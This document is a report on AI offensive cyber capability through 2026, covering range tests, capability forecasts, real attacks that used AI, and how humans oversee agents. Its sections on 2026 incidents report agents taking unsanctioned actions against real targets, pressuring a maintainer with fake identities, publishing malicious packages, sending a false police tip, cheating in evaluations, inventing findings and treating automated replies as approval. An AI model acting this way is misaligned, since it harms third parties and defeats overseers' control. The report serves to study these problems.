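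Automated security software ran during the attacks, but no person or AI monitored the alerts and responded to them. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they did not work well on the range's simulated computers. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A real company's security staff might have noticed the attack during the 15 hours of a typical run and removed the attacker, but the test can't show how often that would have happened.

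The network was also smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud services or real users. That probably made it easier to navigate, but it also gave the models fewer weaknesses to find. In real companies, employees reuse passwords and open malicious emails, and forgotten systems stay connected for years.

AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with attacks, according to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI then launched the model with tighter limits on high-risk security work and extra vetting for users who want broader access. A member of the public who gave the released model the same objective should not expect the same result.

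AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", which is fair in that better supporting software or a larger budget than AISI used could improve the models' results. But the findings don't establish a minimum for what the models could do to a similar company, because the foothold and the lack of defenders made the attack easier.

### Other tests of models working alone

In September 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen compared 18 American and Chinese models (Constantin, 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*). Each model had to find flaws in software and then try to take over a defended corporate network. The firm scored the takeover attempts from network and security logs and ignored the models' own claims of success. This was sensible because Anthropic's agents at the western regional misreported what they had detected.

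Claude Mythos was the only model to complete the intrusion. It took control of the network on every attempt when Booz Allen gave it an employee's stolen login, and it also succeeded without one.

Booz Allen deliberately gave the models no supporting software. When it added some to the model ranked 15th, that model matched Mythos. People wrote the software in advance, but nobody had to steer the model while it worked. A team with an expert and a weak model could therefore easily beat that model alone, yet do no better than the same model with good software. Changing the software around Sonnet 4.5 made a similarly large difference at William & Mary.

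Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra. Its main test, FrontierCyber, uses current commercial and open-source products with no planted flaws, so some challenges require an agent to find an unreported weakness. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the following success rates.

| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
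| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Attack scenarios with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks in evading detection | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which Irregular is reporting to the makers. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

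Both models solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones. Irregular had graded the challenges by predicted difficulty, so its predictions were a poor guide to which ones the models would fail. This could help hybrid teams, because an expert might fairly easily solve some challenges that an agent can't. The doctors in Zöller and colleagues' study improved on language models partly because the doctors and the models made different mistakes. However, the grades are only indirect evidence that experts would succeed where agents fail, because nobody gave the same challenges to people.

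There is far more room for human help on the 140 challenges that GPT-6 Astra failed than on Zero Energy. In the multi-stage scenarios, there is less room than there appears to be. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. If it attempted each scenario the same number of times, the one it never solved accounts for 10 of the 41 percentage points it lost. The other 31 points, about three-quarters of its failures, came from scenarios it solved on another attempt. For most of these failures, an operator who could tell that the attack had failed could run the agent again.

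### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI sorts its models by how much harm they could do, under rules it calls the Preparedness Framework. For cybersecurity, the top level is Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough to place a model there:

- The model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention.
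- The model can devise and carry out a complete new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, one level below Critical. While it was still testing Astra, it said it could not rule out Critical. On 1 September 2026 it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model two days later, explains that the rating means the model can attack many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step" if it has the right tools and access. GPT-6.2 Astra received the same rating in November.

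OpenAI based its decision on automated benchmarks and expert-led assessments. In those assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's announcement does not specify how much the experts directed the model, which matters because the threshold requires the model to work without human intervention. The Zero Energy runs are better evidence on this point because the models received only an objective. AISI considers its results to support the rating, particularly the second condition.

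Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, which seems to contradict this. But OpenAI and Irregular may define "hardened" differently. Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices, but it had no security team and the models started with a foothold, so a stricter tester might not count it as fully hardened. Neither company says exactly which protections a target needs to qualify.

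Both conditions concern what a model can do by itself, so a hybrid team could be dangerous even if its model falls below the threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol falls below it and failed every run on Zero Energy, but an expert working with the model might have succeeded. If so, the capability to take over such a network existed months before any model reached Critical. OpenAI could have learned this only by testing the team.

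### What a person could add to a perfect score

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs AISI observed, so a person could not have raised the number of successes, and might have lowered it by steering the agent away from an approach that would have worked. The agent's underlying success rate may still be below 100%, since an agent that succeeds 78% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

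Zorz reports that AISI lists human steering as one of the things that could improve the agent's results. On this version of Zero Energy, the results could improve only in speed, cost, stealth or restraint.

The median run took almost three times as long as the fastest, so there is some room to improve speed. An expert who recognised early that a line of attack was hopeless could save many hours. The operator could also save time without an expert by starting 12 runs at once and stopping them all when the first succeeds. If every run costs as much per hour as the fastest one, this would take a little over five hours and cost about $600. An expert is worth adding only if they can match that time for less money.

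A person has even less room to reduce the cost of an attack. Halving the cost of a median run would save $84, which would probably pay an expert to follow the attack for an hour or so at most. An expert could therefore lower the total cost only by intervening briefly, and the agent would have to detect when it needed help.

Human help seems more promising for stealth, because GPT-6 Astra barely improved there while it got better at nearly everything else. It succeeded in 52% of Irregular's evasion tasks, slightly more than its predecessor. Repeated attempts would also be riskier against defenders who respond. Twelve agents attacking one network at the same time are easier to notice than one, and a failed attack may lead the defenders to close the route that the next attempt would have used. An expert who knows which actions attract attention could then be more valuable than another run. This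 is uncertain, because an agent penalized for every alert might learn to avoid detection without human help.

Restraint means staying within the permitted targets and methods. The agent in Yu and colleagues' penetration test left the permitted scope far more often when it worked alone than when it worked with people. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A company paying for a security test has a strong interest in avoiding such behaviour, while a criminal may care only when it risks exposing the attack.

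### The missing comparison

AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy, and its results for The Last Ones and Cooling Tower came from models working alone. The 20 hours AISI gives for an expert to complete The Last Ones is an estimate, so it can't serve as a measured human baseline. These tests show that an agent can take over certain networks by itself, but they don't show whether a human-AI team would do better or worse.

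Yu and colleagues compared a lone agent with AI-assisted people on one network, and which did better depended on the measure. The agent scored higher than the average assisted person, but most of the assisted people reached the internal network and the agent did not. On a range like Zero Energy, where success means taking over one protected part of the network, a similar group of assisted people might have done better than the agent. But Yu and colleagues used a weaker model and ran it alone only once.

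Comparing human-AI teams with lone agents on Zero Energy would require a model that still fails there. With GPT-6.2 Astra, both would probably succeed nearly every time, so the comparison would show little about what the humans add. GPT-5.6 Sol would be a better choice because it failed every run. Researchers could give one group of experts GPT-5.6 Sol, give another group the same time without any AI, and run the model alone with a much larger budget and the best available software. If only the experts with the model succeeded, the team would have done something that neither experts nor the model could do alone.

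The experts should not know the route that the Astra models found, or they would only be passing on another agent's discovery. The range would also need a separate test with active defenders, because a person's help might determine whether an attack succeeds against them, even if it adds nothing on an undefended network.

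## What the record implies for forecasts of autonomous offensive capability

Forecasts of AI-driven hacking are usually based on what a model can do alone. If an expert working with a model can carry out an attack a year before a model can do it alone, such a forecast dates the danger a year too late. The size of the error depends on how far ahead human-AI teams are and how long their lead lasts.

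### Three phases and the price of computing power

*Cyborg Periods*, a 2023 forum post from the ACS research group, divides the history of a task into three phases. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period (the team period), teams of people and AI outperform either alone. In the AI period, people's contribution is "negligible to negative". According to the post, some tasks may never reach the last phase, and others may skip the middle one. It placed chess in the AI period and programming in the cyborg period. It listed cybersecurity among the fields that could matter a lot but did not assign it a phase.

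Readers disputed the chess example in the comments. One argued that a team can't be worse than its engine, because the person can always play the engine's move. An earlier comment had argued that if the person's advice is much worse than the AI's in 99.9% of cases, the team gains only if it can recognise the other 0.1%, which may be hard to do reliably.

Another objection came from a commenter who guessed that extra hardware could replace whatever a correspondence champion still adds, and who would therefore count chess as being in the AI period for most practical purposes. The same discussion includes a test based on how someone would spend $1,000 on a task. They would spend it all on human labour in the human period, all on AI in the AI period, and some on each in between. By this test, the team period can end while a champion with an engine still beats the same engine on the same computer.

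The test is easy to apply to hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168, so $1,000 buys almost six runs. Suppose two hours of an expert's time cost as much as one run, and each run on some harder network has a 10% chance of success. Six independent runs would have a 47% chance of at least one success, and five would have a 41% chance. The expert would be worth the money if they raised the success rate of each of the remaining five runs from 10% to 12%. The expert would be worth even more if every run failed at the same obstacle, because a sixth run would then add almost nothing. Computing power replaces the person most easily where the agent already succeeds fairly often and a failed attempt does no harm.

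### How long teams have stayed ahead

In chess, human-AI teams outperformed AI working alone from 2005 or earlier until about 2014 in games of an hour or two, and until some time between 2017 and 2020 in correspondence games. The record for hacking is much shorter and includes few comparisons between a team and the same AI working alone.

| Type of contest | Latest sign that people added something | First sign that they no longer did |
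|---|---|---|
| Easy and medium puzzles | 2025, when hints rescued a stuck agent at William & Mary | Spring 2026, when automated systems filled the top ten at BSidesSF |
| The hardest puzzles | July 2026, when an autonomous agent came 18th at Codegate | None |
| Live network defence | April 2026, when Claude agents came seventh in the national collegiate final | None |
| Simulated networks without active defenders | 2026, when assisted testers got further into a network than one run of their agent alone | December 2026, when AISI reported a perfect score on Zero Energy |

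The starting dates are even less certain. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in early 2024 completed apprentice-level cyber tasks just over 10% of the time, so an experienced player would have got little help from them on whole challenges. Counting from then, the team period for easy and medium puzzles lasted about two years. But the human teams at DEF CON in 2016 could use automatic program analysis tools. If those tools count as AI, the period lasted about a decade, much as it did in chess.

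For the hardest puzzles and live defence, the team period may have ended without anyone noticing, because the latest results predate GPT-6 Astra.

Chess may be a poor guide to how long human-AI teams will outperform autonomous AI in other fields. Its rules never change, and its engines improved slowly enough for a player to spend years learning what one engine did badly. Seventeen years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, teams could still hold a small lead over engines. The models AISI tested went from failing most apprentice-level tasks to taking over Zero Energy in under three years. A person who learns one agent's habits may find that the next model doesn't share them, which would make the period when teams lead shorter than it was in chess.

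Other differences from chess could make this period longer. Defenders install new software and change their methods, so an attacker regularly meets systems that were not in any model's training data. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn from the results, while an attacker on a real network may never find out why an attempt failed. Some differences could shorten the period and others could lengthen it, and simply copying the ten years from chess gives forecasters no good way to weigh them.

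### What a time horizon measures

AISI's time horizons are the most systematic evidence on how quickly AI is improving at cyber tasks. AISI estimates how long an expert would need for each of its narrow cyber tasks. It timed people on over a third of the tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

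The choice of 80% makes a large difference. Researchers typically fit a curve in which success falls as tasks get longer, such as

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is then *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*). If *h* is eight hours and *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is two hours. If *b* is 0.5, it is only 30 minutes. Two models that look equal at 50% can therefore be very different at 80%, and an attacker who gets only one attempt will care more about the second figure.

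AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Older models rarely gained from more tokens because they lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. Since November 2025, AISI and Irregular have found that models can benefit from 10 to 50 times as many tokens. The cap therefore limits new models more than old ones and probably hides some progress. But without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their time horizons.

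### Doubling times

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months at both the 50% and 80% success rates. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. With any single model left out, the later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Other researchers found similar rates. Peters (2025) measured a doubling time of about five months in June 2025, using five sets of offensive tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate by the research firm Lyptus, which tested ten professional security experts. Data on general software tasks from METR, the non-profit that developed the time-horizon method, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

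| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time | Horizon of the best models at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | About 5 months | 6 minutes |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | Over an hour, at 50% |
| Lyptus, 2026 | 50% | 5.7 months since 2024, 9.8 since 2019 | About 3 hours |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months since late 2024 | – |

Some of AISI's revision may come from the choice of starting date. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* traces the 50% horizon back to early 2023, when it was under ten minutes, while the newer estimate leaves out the slower years. Lyptus also gets a much shorter doubling time when it counts from 2024.

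The estimates agree more closely on how fast the 50% horizon is growing than on how long it is. Around the middle of 2025, Peters put it at 6 minutes and AISI put it at over an hour. Peters used different tasks from AISI and gave the models only one attempt at each. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, so two forecasters who agreed on a five-month doubling time could still disagree by 16 or 17 months about when AI will reach a given horizon.

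The revised rate matters just as much for longer forecasts. Reaching a 40-hour working week from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes takes 7.2 doublings. Counting from that model's release in September 2025, AI would reach 40 hours in mid-2030 at the original rate and in mid-2028 at the revised rate.

Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and it could not measure the size of the jump because its tasks were too easy. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and all six every time when AISI removed the token cap.

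If a model never fails, its results don't determine the curve. Its horizon lies beyond the longest task, and the estimate depends on how steeply success would fall on longer tasks that AISI doesn't have. Repeating the same six tasks doesn't solve this. A model that could master only 70% of all possible tasks of this length would still master all six in a random sample about 12% of the time. AISI also has few human timings for these six tasks, so their lengths are uncertain.

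These problems affect the exact numbers more than the direction of the trend. A forecaster can be confident that the models improved quickly in early 2026 but shouldn't derive a new doubling time from Mythos and GPT-5.5. By the time GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, time horizons on this set of tasks could no longer measure how much the best models had improved.

### When the same capability becomes freely available

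The strongest models are closed, meaning that users can access them only through the developer, who can refuse requests and ban accounts. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. A forecast of what most attackers can do has to allow for the time open-weight models take to match the strongest closed ones.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts that delay at four to seven months in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open model AISI tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026 and performed about as well on 70 narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has few ranges to test on. A joint British and American assessment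 in July found that another open model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American closed models.

If the four-to-seven-month lag held, an open-weight model matching April's Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026, and one matching GPT-6 Astra would follow between January and April 2027. AISI warns against extrapolating this way, because GLM-5.2 caught up with models from before the jump in April. Developers of open models may need longer to reproduce that jump.

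Price could matter as much as the lag. A 100-million-token attempt on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. An operator could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus.

A skilled operator might also make up for some of the lag. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on the range until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking knowledge for the next step or lost track of a long task. An expert could help with the first problem, but someone with much less knowledge might fix the second by restarting the agent with a short summary.

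### Four milestones that forecasts often merge

"Autonomous hacking" can mean at least four different achievements. A headline about one of them can easily pass for news about another.

| Milestone | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Solving puzzles alone | Passed for easy and medium contests, but not for the hardest |
| Taking over an undefended network alone | Passed in April 2026 |
| Succeeding alone against active defenders | No clear public demonstration |
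| Running a real operation with no human decisions | No public case |

The dates depend on how strictly one defines each milestone. Mythos Preview reached the second milestone by completing The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. If the definition requires reliable success on a network with stronger protections, the date moves to December, when AISI published the Zero Energy results. In both tests, the models started inside the network and no one responded to the alerts.

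Several results come close to the third milestone. Mythos took over Booz Allen's defended test network, but security software is easier to plan around than staff who investigate and change things during the attack. At the national collegiate final, an attacker's agent, running while its operators were at lunch, broke into a machine that Claude agents were defending. However, people had chosen the target and planned the wider attack, and the defenders were not a professional security team. The Claude agents' seventh place in that contest is not evidence of how well they attack, since they were only defending.

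AI agents have also attacked real targets without a human deciding that they should. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. These incidents fall short of the fourth milestone because people had set up the tests and given the agents a hacking task, and the agents did not run a whole operation from choosing a victim to using what they stole.

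### What people still do in real operations

Public threat reports are the main evidence on the fourth milestone. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final selection of data to take.

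Anthropic estimates that people did 10–20% of the total work. Its two examples suggest that reviewing and approving Claude's work took a smaller share. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. If the longer reviews went with the longer runs, people supplied 3–5% of the time at these stages. The rest of their effort presumably went into work outside these stages, such as choosing targets.

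One practical reason for the operators to stay involved was that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. An espionage campaign has no flag checker to reject such claims, so someone had to check them. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Few attackers worked this way at the time. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware, and only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They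 also selected accounts with enough detail to analyse, and these may not be typical.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the 2025 method had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. In most of the operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One Russian espionage group used agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild it when they did. Its operators intervened mainly to refine the agents' instructions. In a criminal group's data theft, which lasted about 34 hours, agents did nearly all the work.

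None of these hacking operations used Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, so the operations show what attackers could do with AI some way behind the frontier. Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusually notable.

Evidence from victims is more recent but reveals less about who made the decisions. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reports an attack that the Commission first detected on 22 October. The attackers reportedly used Artex, a free hacking framework that runs on commercial AI models. The attack reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems for more than ten days, although the Commission took some services offline itself as a precaution. The FBI has warned that some intrusions using Artex went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. That speed suggests a lot of automation,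 but a person could still have approved several steps.

In late September, British officials had seen no rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software fixes. But *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used known weaknesses and tools that a typical attacker could already get. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but also noisy and therefore easy to detect, which fits the slow progress on evasion that Irregular measured in GPT-6 Astra.

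No public report describes a real operation without human decisions, but this is weak evidence that none has happened. Anthropic can report only the misuse of Claude that it detects. If someone ran an autonomous campaign with an open-weight model on their own computers, the victims would see the intrusions but wouldn't know whether a person had approved them.

The fourth milestone is also a poor measure of danger. An attacker wants something from a particular victim, so a person will usually choose the target even if an agent could. The NCSC's forecasts don't depend on full autonomy. Its *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, and hybrid teams could carry them out.

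### Whether a lasting team advantage delays harm

If serious attacks still need a skilled person, their number is limited by the time skilled people have. Such people are scarce, expect pay and can be arrested. An AI that needed no help would remove all of these limits at once. On this argument, each additional year that human-AI teams outperform autonomous AI gives defenders another year to fix old weaknesses before the number of attackers grows.

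But AI also lets each available person run more operations at once. If an operation needs a person for 10–20% of the work, one operator can run five to ten in parallel. If it needs them for only 4% of the time, as in Anthropic's examples, the same operator could in principle run 25. The number of experts still limits how many operations can run, but that limit is much higher than before.

Teams also reach a given capability before AI does alone. *Cyborg Periods* notes that teams in the middle phase are by definition more powerful than people were in the first. Time horizons give a rough measure of this head start. If a team can reliably complete tasks *k* times as long as the AI can alone, it is ahead by log₂ *k* doublings of the time horizon. Nobody has measured *k* for hacking, but a team that could handle tasks four times as long would be ahead by 16 months if the horizon doubles every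 eight months, and by about nine months if it doubles every 4.7. Faster progress therefore shortens the head start even if *k* stays the same.

Whether a large team advantage does more to hasten harm or to delay it depends on the attacker. A state agency already employs experts, so the advantage mostly makes it more dangerous sooner. Criminals without such skills gain little until the AI can work with an ordinary operator, so a lasting need for experts delays the harm they do.

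The evidence suggests that this delay was already shrinking in 2026. Guru and colleagues found that attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of their risk score (*r* = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. Claude graded that skill from the attackers' prompts and use of tools, which may have obscured the relationship. Anthropic later described multi-victim campaigns, run by a lone activist and various criminals, that would have needed several skilled people a year earlier. People still made decisions in these operations, but choosing victims and looking through stolen files take less expertise than breaking in.

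Attackers and defenders could also stop needing experts at different times. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers, and that automated defences are too immature to rely on. If that continues, attackers will be able to expand by buying more computing power while defenders still have to recruit and train people.

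## What the record implies for human oversight

Operators have two reasons to keep a person involved in an agent's work. The person may improve the result, as the hints to the stuck agent at William & Mary did. The person may also have authority over what the agent is allowed to do, whether or not they could do the work themselves. A company doesn't need to be better at hacking than the security tester it hires to decide which of its systems the tester may attack, and this is still true when the tester is an agent.

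Human oversight can still be necessary when it no longer improves an AI's performance. A supervisor could not have raised GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on the Zero Energy range, but on a real network someone would still have to decide whether to attack, which machines were off limits and when to stop. This difference is hard to see in chess, because an engine playing alone can't harm anyone outside the game.

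Competition then rewards firms for removing the human supervisor. Suppose two firms sell security tests and use the same agent. At one firm, an employee approves the agent's important actions, which adds a day to each test and catches nothing in 19 tests out of 20. The other firm has no supervisor, so it delivers sooner and charges less. In the twentieth test, its agent damages a stranger's computer. If the stranger never learns who did it, the second firm keeps its advantage over the first.

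The strength of this pressure depends on what the customer counts as a good result. In Yu and colleagues' penetration test, the agent alone scored about 10 points more than the average assisted person, but it also took 73 actions outside the permitted scope, against a median of 5.5 for assisted people. If the experts had deducted about 0.15 points for each out-of-scope action, the agent would have lost its lead (treating the median as an average). By comparison, the agent's typical finding was worth about 3.5 points. A customer who even mildly disliked out-of-scope actions would therefore have preferred the team, while a criminal might not have cared about them.

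### Supervisors in name only

The opposing view is that a slow or inattentive supervisor only appears to be in control, which may be worse than having no supervisor. Customers relax because someone is nominally in charge, and the operator spends less on other safeguards. When something goes wrong, people blame the supervisor, who had no realistic chance of preventing it.

Research on automation bias and complacency strongly supports this view. Students at William & Mary rarely rejected a suggestion, and even Microsoft's professional analysts often accepted the agent's false reassurances.

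But these people had to find errors in an agent's work. Authority also includes decisions that don't require this, such as choosing the target or forbidding tests during payroll week. Someone who could never audit a penetration test can make both decisions well. The objection is much stronger against a supervisor whose only power is to veto actions they don't understand.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026

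Authority matters when agents exceed their instructions, as several did in 2026. The most thoroughly investigated case came from AISI's own testing. According to AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026, the institute ran a security challenge 122 times on two cyber ranges with seven models. It had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous behaviour. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

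Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) were affected. GPT-5.6 Sol had one affected run out of 35. The nine Mythos 5 runs are not independent evidence, because later agents found and used accounts and other material that one agent had left behind.

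In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

A faulty prompt led the agents in some runs to believe that no permitted solution existed. That can't fully explain their behaviour, since some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed. AISI also can't be certain when the agents thought they were in a test. Four days before the first of these actions, AISI had published its finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. It now accepts that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved.

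Anthropic has assessed four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. The prompts said that Claude had no internet access, but the connection had been left open by mistake. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. When researchers re-ran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the environment was real, it still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

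AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) explains that a language model simulated everything outside the agent, so nothing the agent did could reach a real system. A *supply-chain attack* targets software that other people will later install. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that Astra completed such an attack, on a project outside its task, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, although AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5. Astra may have recognised the simulation, which AISI thinks could explain some of its behaviour.

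More capable models do not always overstep more. In OpenAI's alignment tests, taken together, Astra was less prone to breaking security and safety rules than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is compatible with Astra doing worse in AISI's scenarios. When Anthropic recreated elements of the earlier incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Training may therefore be reducing the problem, but these models still overstep often in tests where they are tempted to.

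All of these cases come from hacking tests without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But Claude models have already overstepped in milder ways during more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes them running commands on an outside server, submitting a sensitive form and reaching data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

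In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached an investigator. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping.

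People often took a long time to find out.

| Incident | When it happened | When the tester or developer noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts on real targets during AISI's test | 25 to 28 July 2026 | 28 July |
| False police tip by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 July 2026 | 28 September |
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August |

### Approving what the agent does

Oversight designs differ in what they ask a person to notice, how quickly, and with what information.

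| Design | What the person must notice | Time available | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | One harmful action among many harmless ones | Seconds | What each action does and where it leads |
| Approve a few consequential steps | Whether one proposed action is acceptable | As long as the agent can wait | The action, its target and its likely effects |
| Monitor and stop | That a run has gone wrong | Less time than the harm takes | A live record of what the agent has done |
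| Set limits beforehand | What an agent might try | Days or weeks | Which systems are in scope and how similar agents have behaved |

Approving every step becomes a less reliable form of control as the number of steps grows. If GPT-6.2 Astra took one action a minute, its median run of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy would require about 920 approvals. Students at William & Mary typically took 23 seconds over each suggested command, and they had far fewer to review. At that pace, a supervisor would spend nearly six hours on approvals, almost all of them for harmless actions, and people are bad at staying alert under those conditions.

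Individual steps in an attack can also look innocent. In AISI's simulations, Astra sometimes sent a project harmless contributions before the malicious one. A reviewer who judged each contribution separately would have had no reason to reject the first few.

Some evidence does favour looking at steps separately, though. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of output from the incident with the malicious package, without the earlier context. They were much more likely to recognise a real system than the copy that had been working on the task. Similarly, in Microsoft's experiment, analysts who never saw the agent's false reassurance missed far fewer of the malicious emails. Reviewers may therefore do best with a full record of the agent's actions but without its explanation of them, at least until they have formed their own view.

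Asking for approval only at consequential steps gives the reviewer time to do this. The maintainer who refused the malicious code is the best example from the summer of 2026, even though AISI had not appointed them to supervise anything. They knew the project and had one proposed change to judge. The code could not be added without their approval, even if the agent used its false identities to pressure them.

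This design requires someone to decide beforehand which steps are consequential, and they can easily miss one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. An approval rule built from the same list would probably have allowed the false police tip without human approval.

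Leaving the agent to decide when to ask is also risky. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which is encouraging. But the only reply it got was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as a yes, even after noting that no human had written it. Asking for approval protects people only if the agent can't act until a person answers. If an operator sets up an automatic reply to keep the agent working overnight, the agent can still ask for approval, but no person decides whether to give it.

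The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign used a version of this design. They approved Claude's work at a few critical points, in reviews that took only minutes. When reviews are that short, even a competitive operator can keep a person involved. But the arrangement served the attackers' interests, and their victims had no say in what the reviewers approved. Human authority makes an operation safer for other people only when the person who holds it cares about them or answers to someone who does.

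### Watching and stopping

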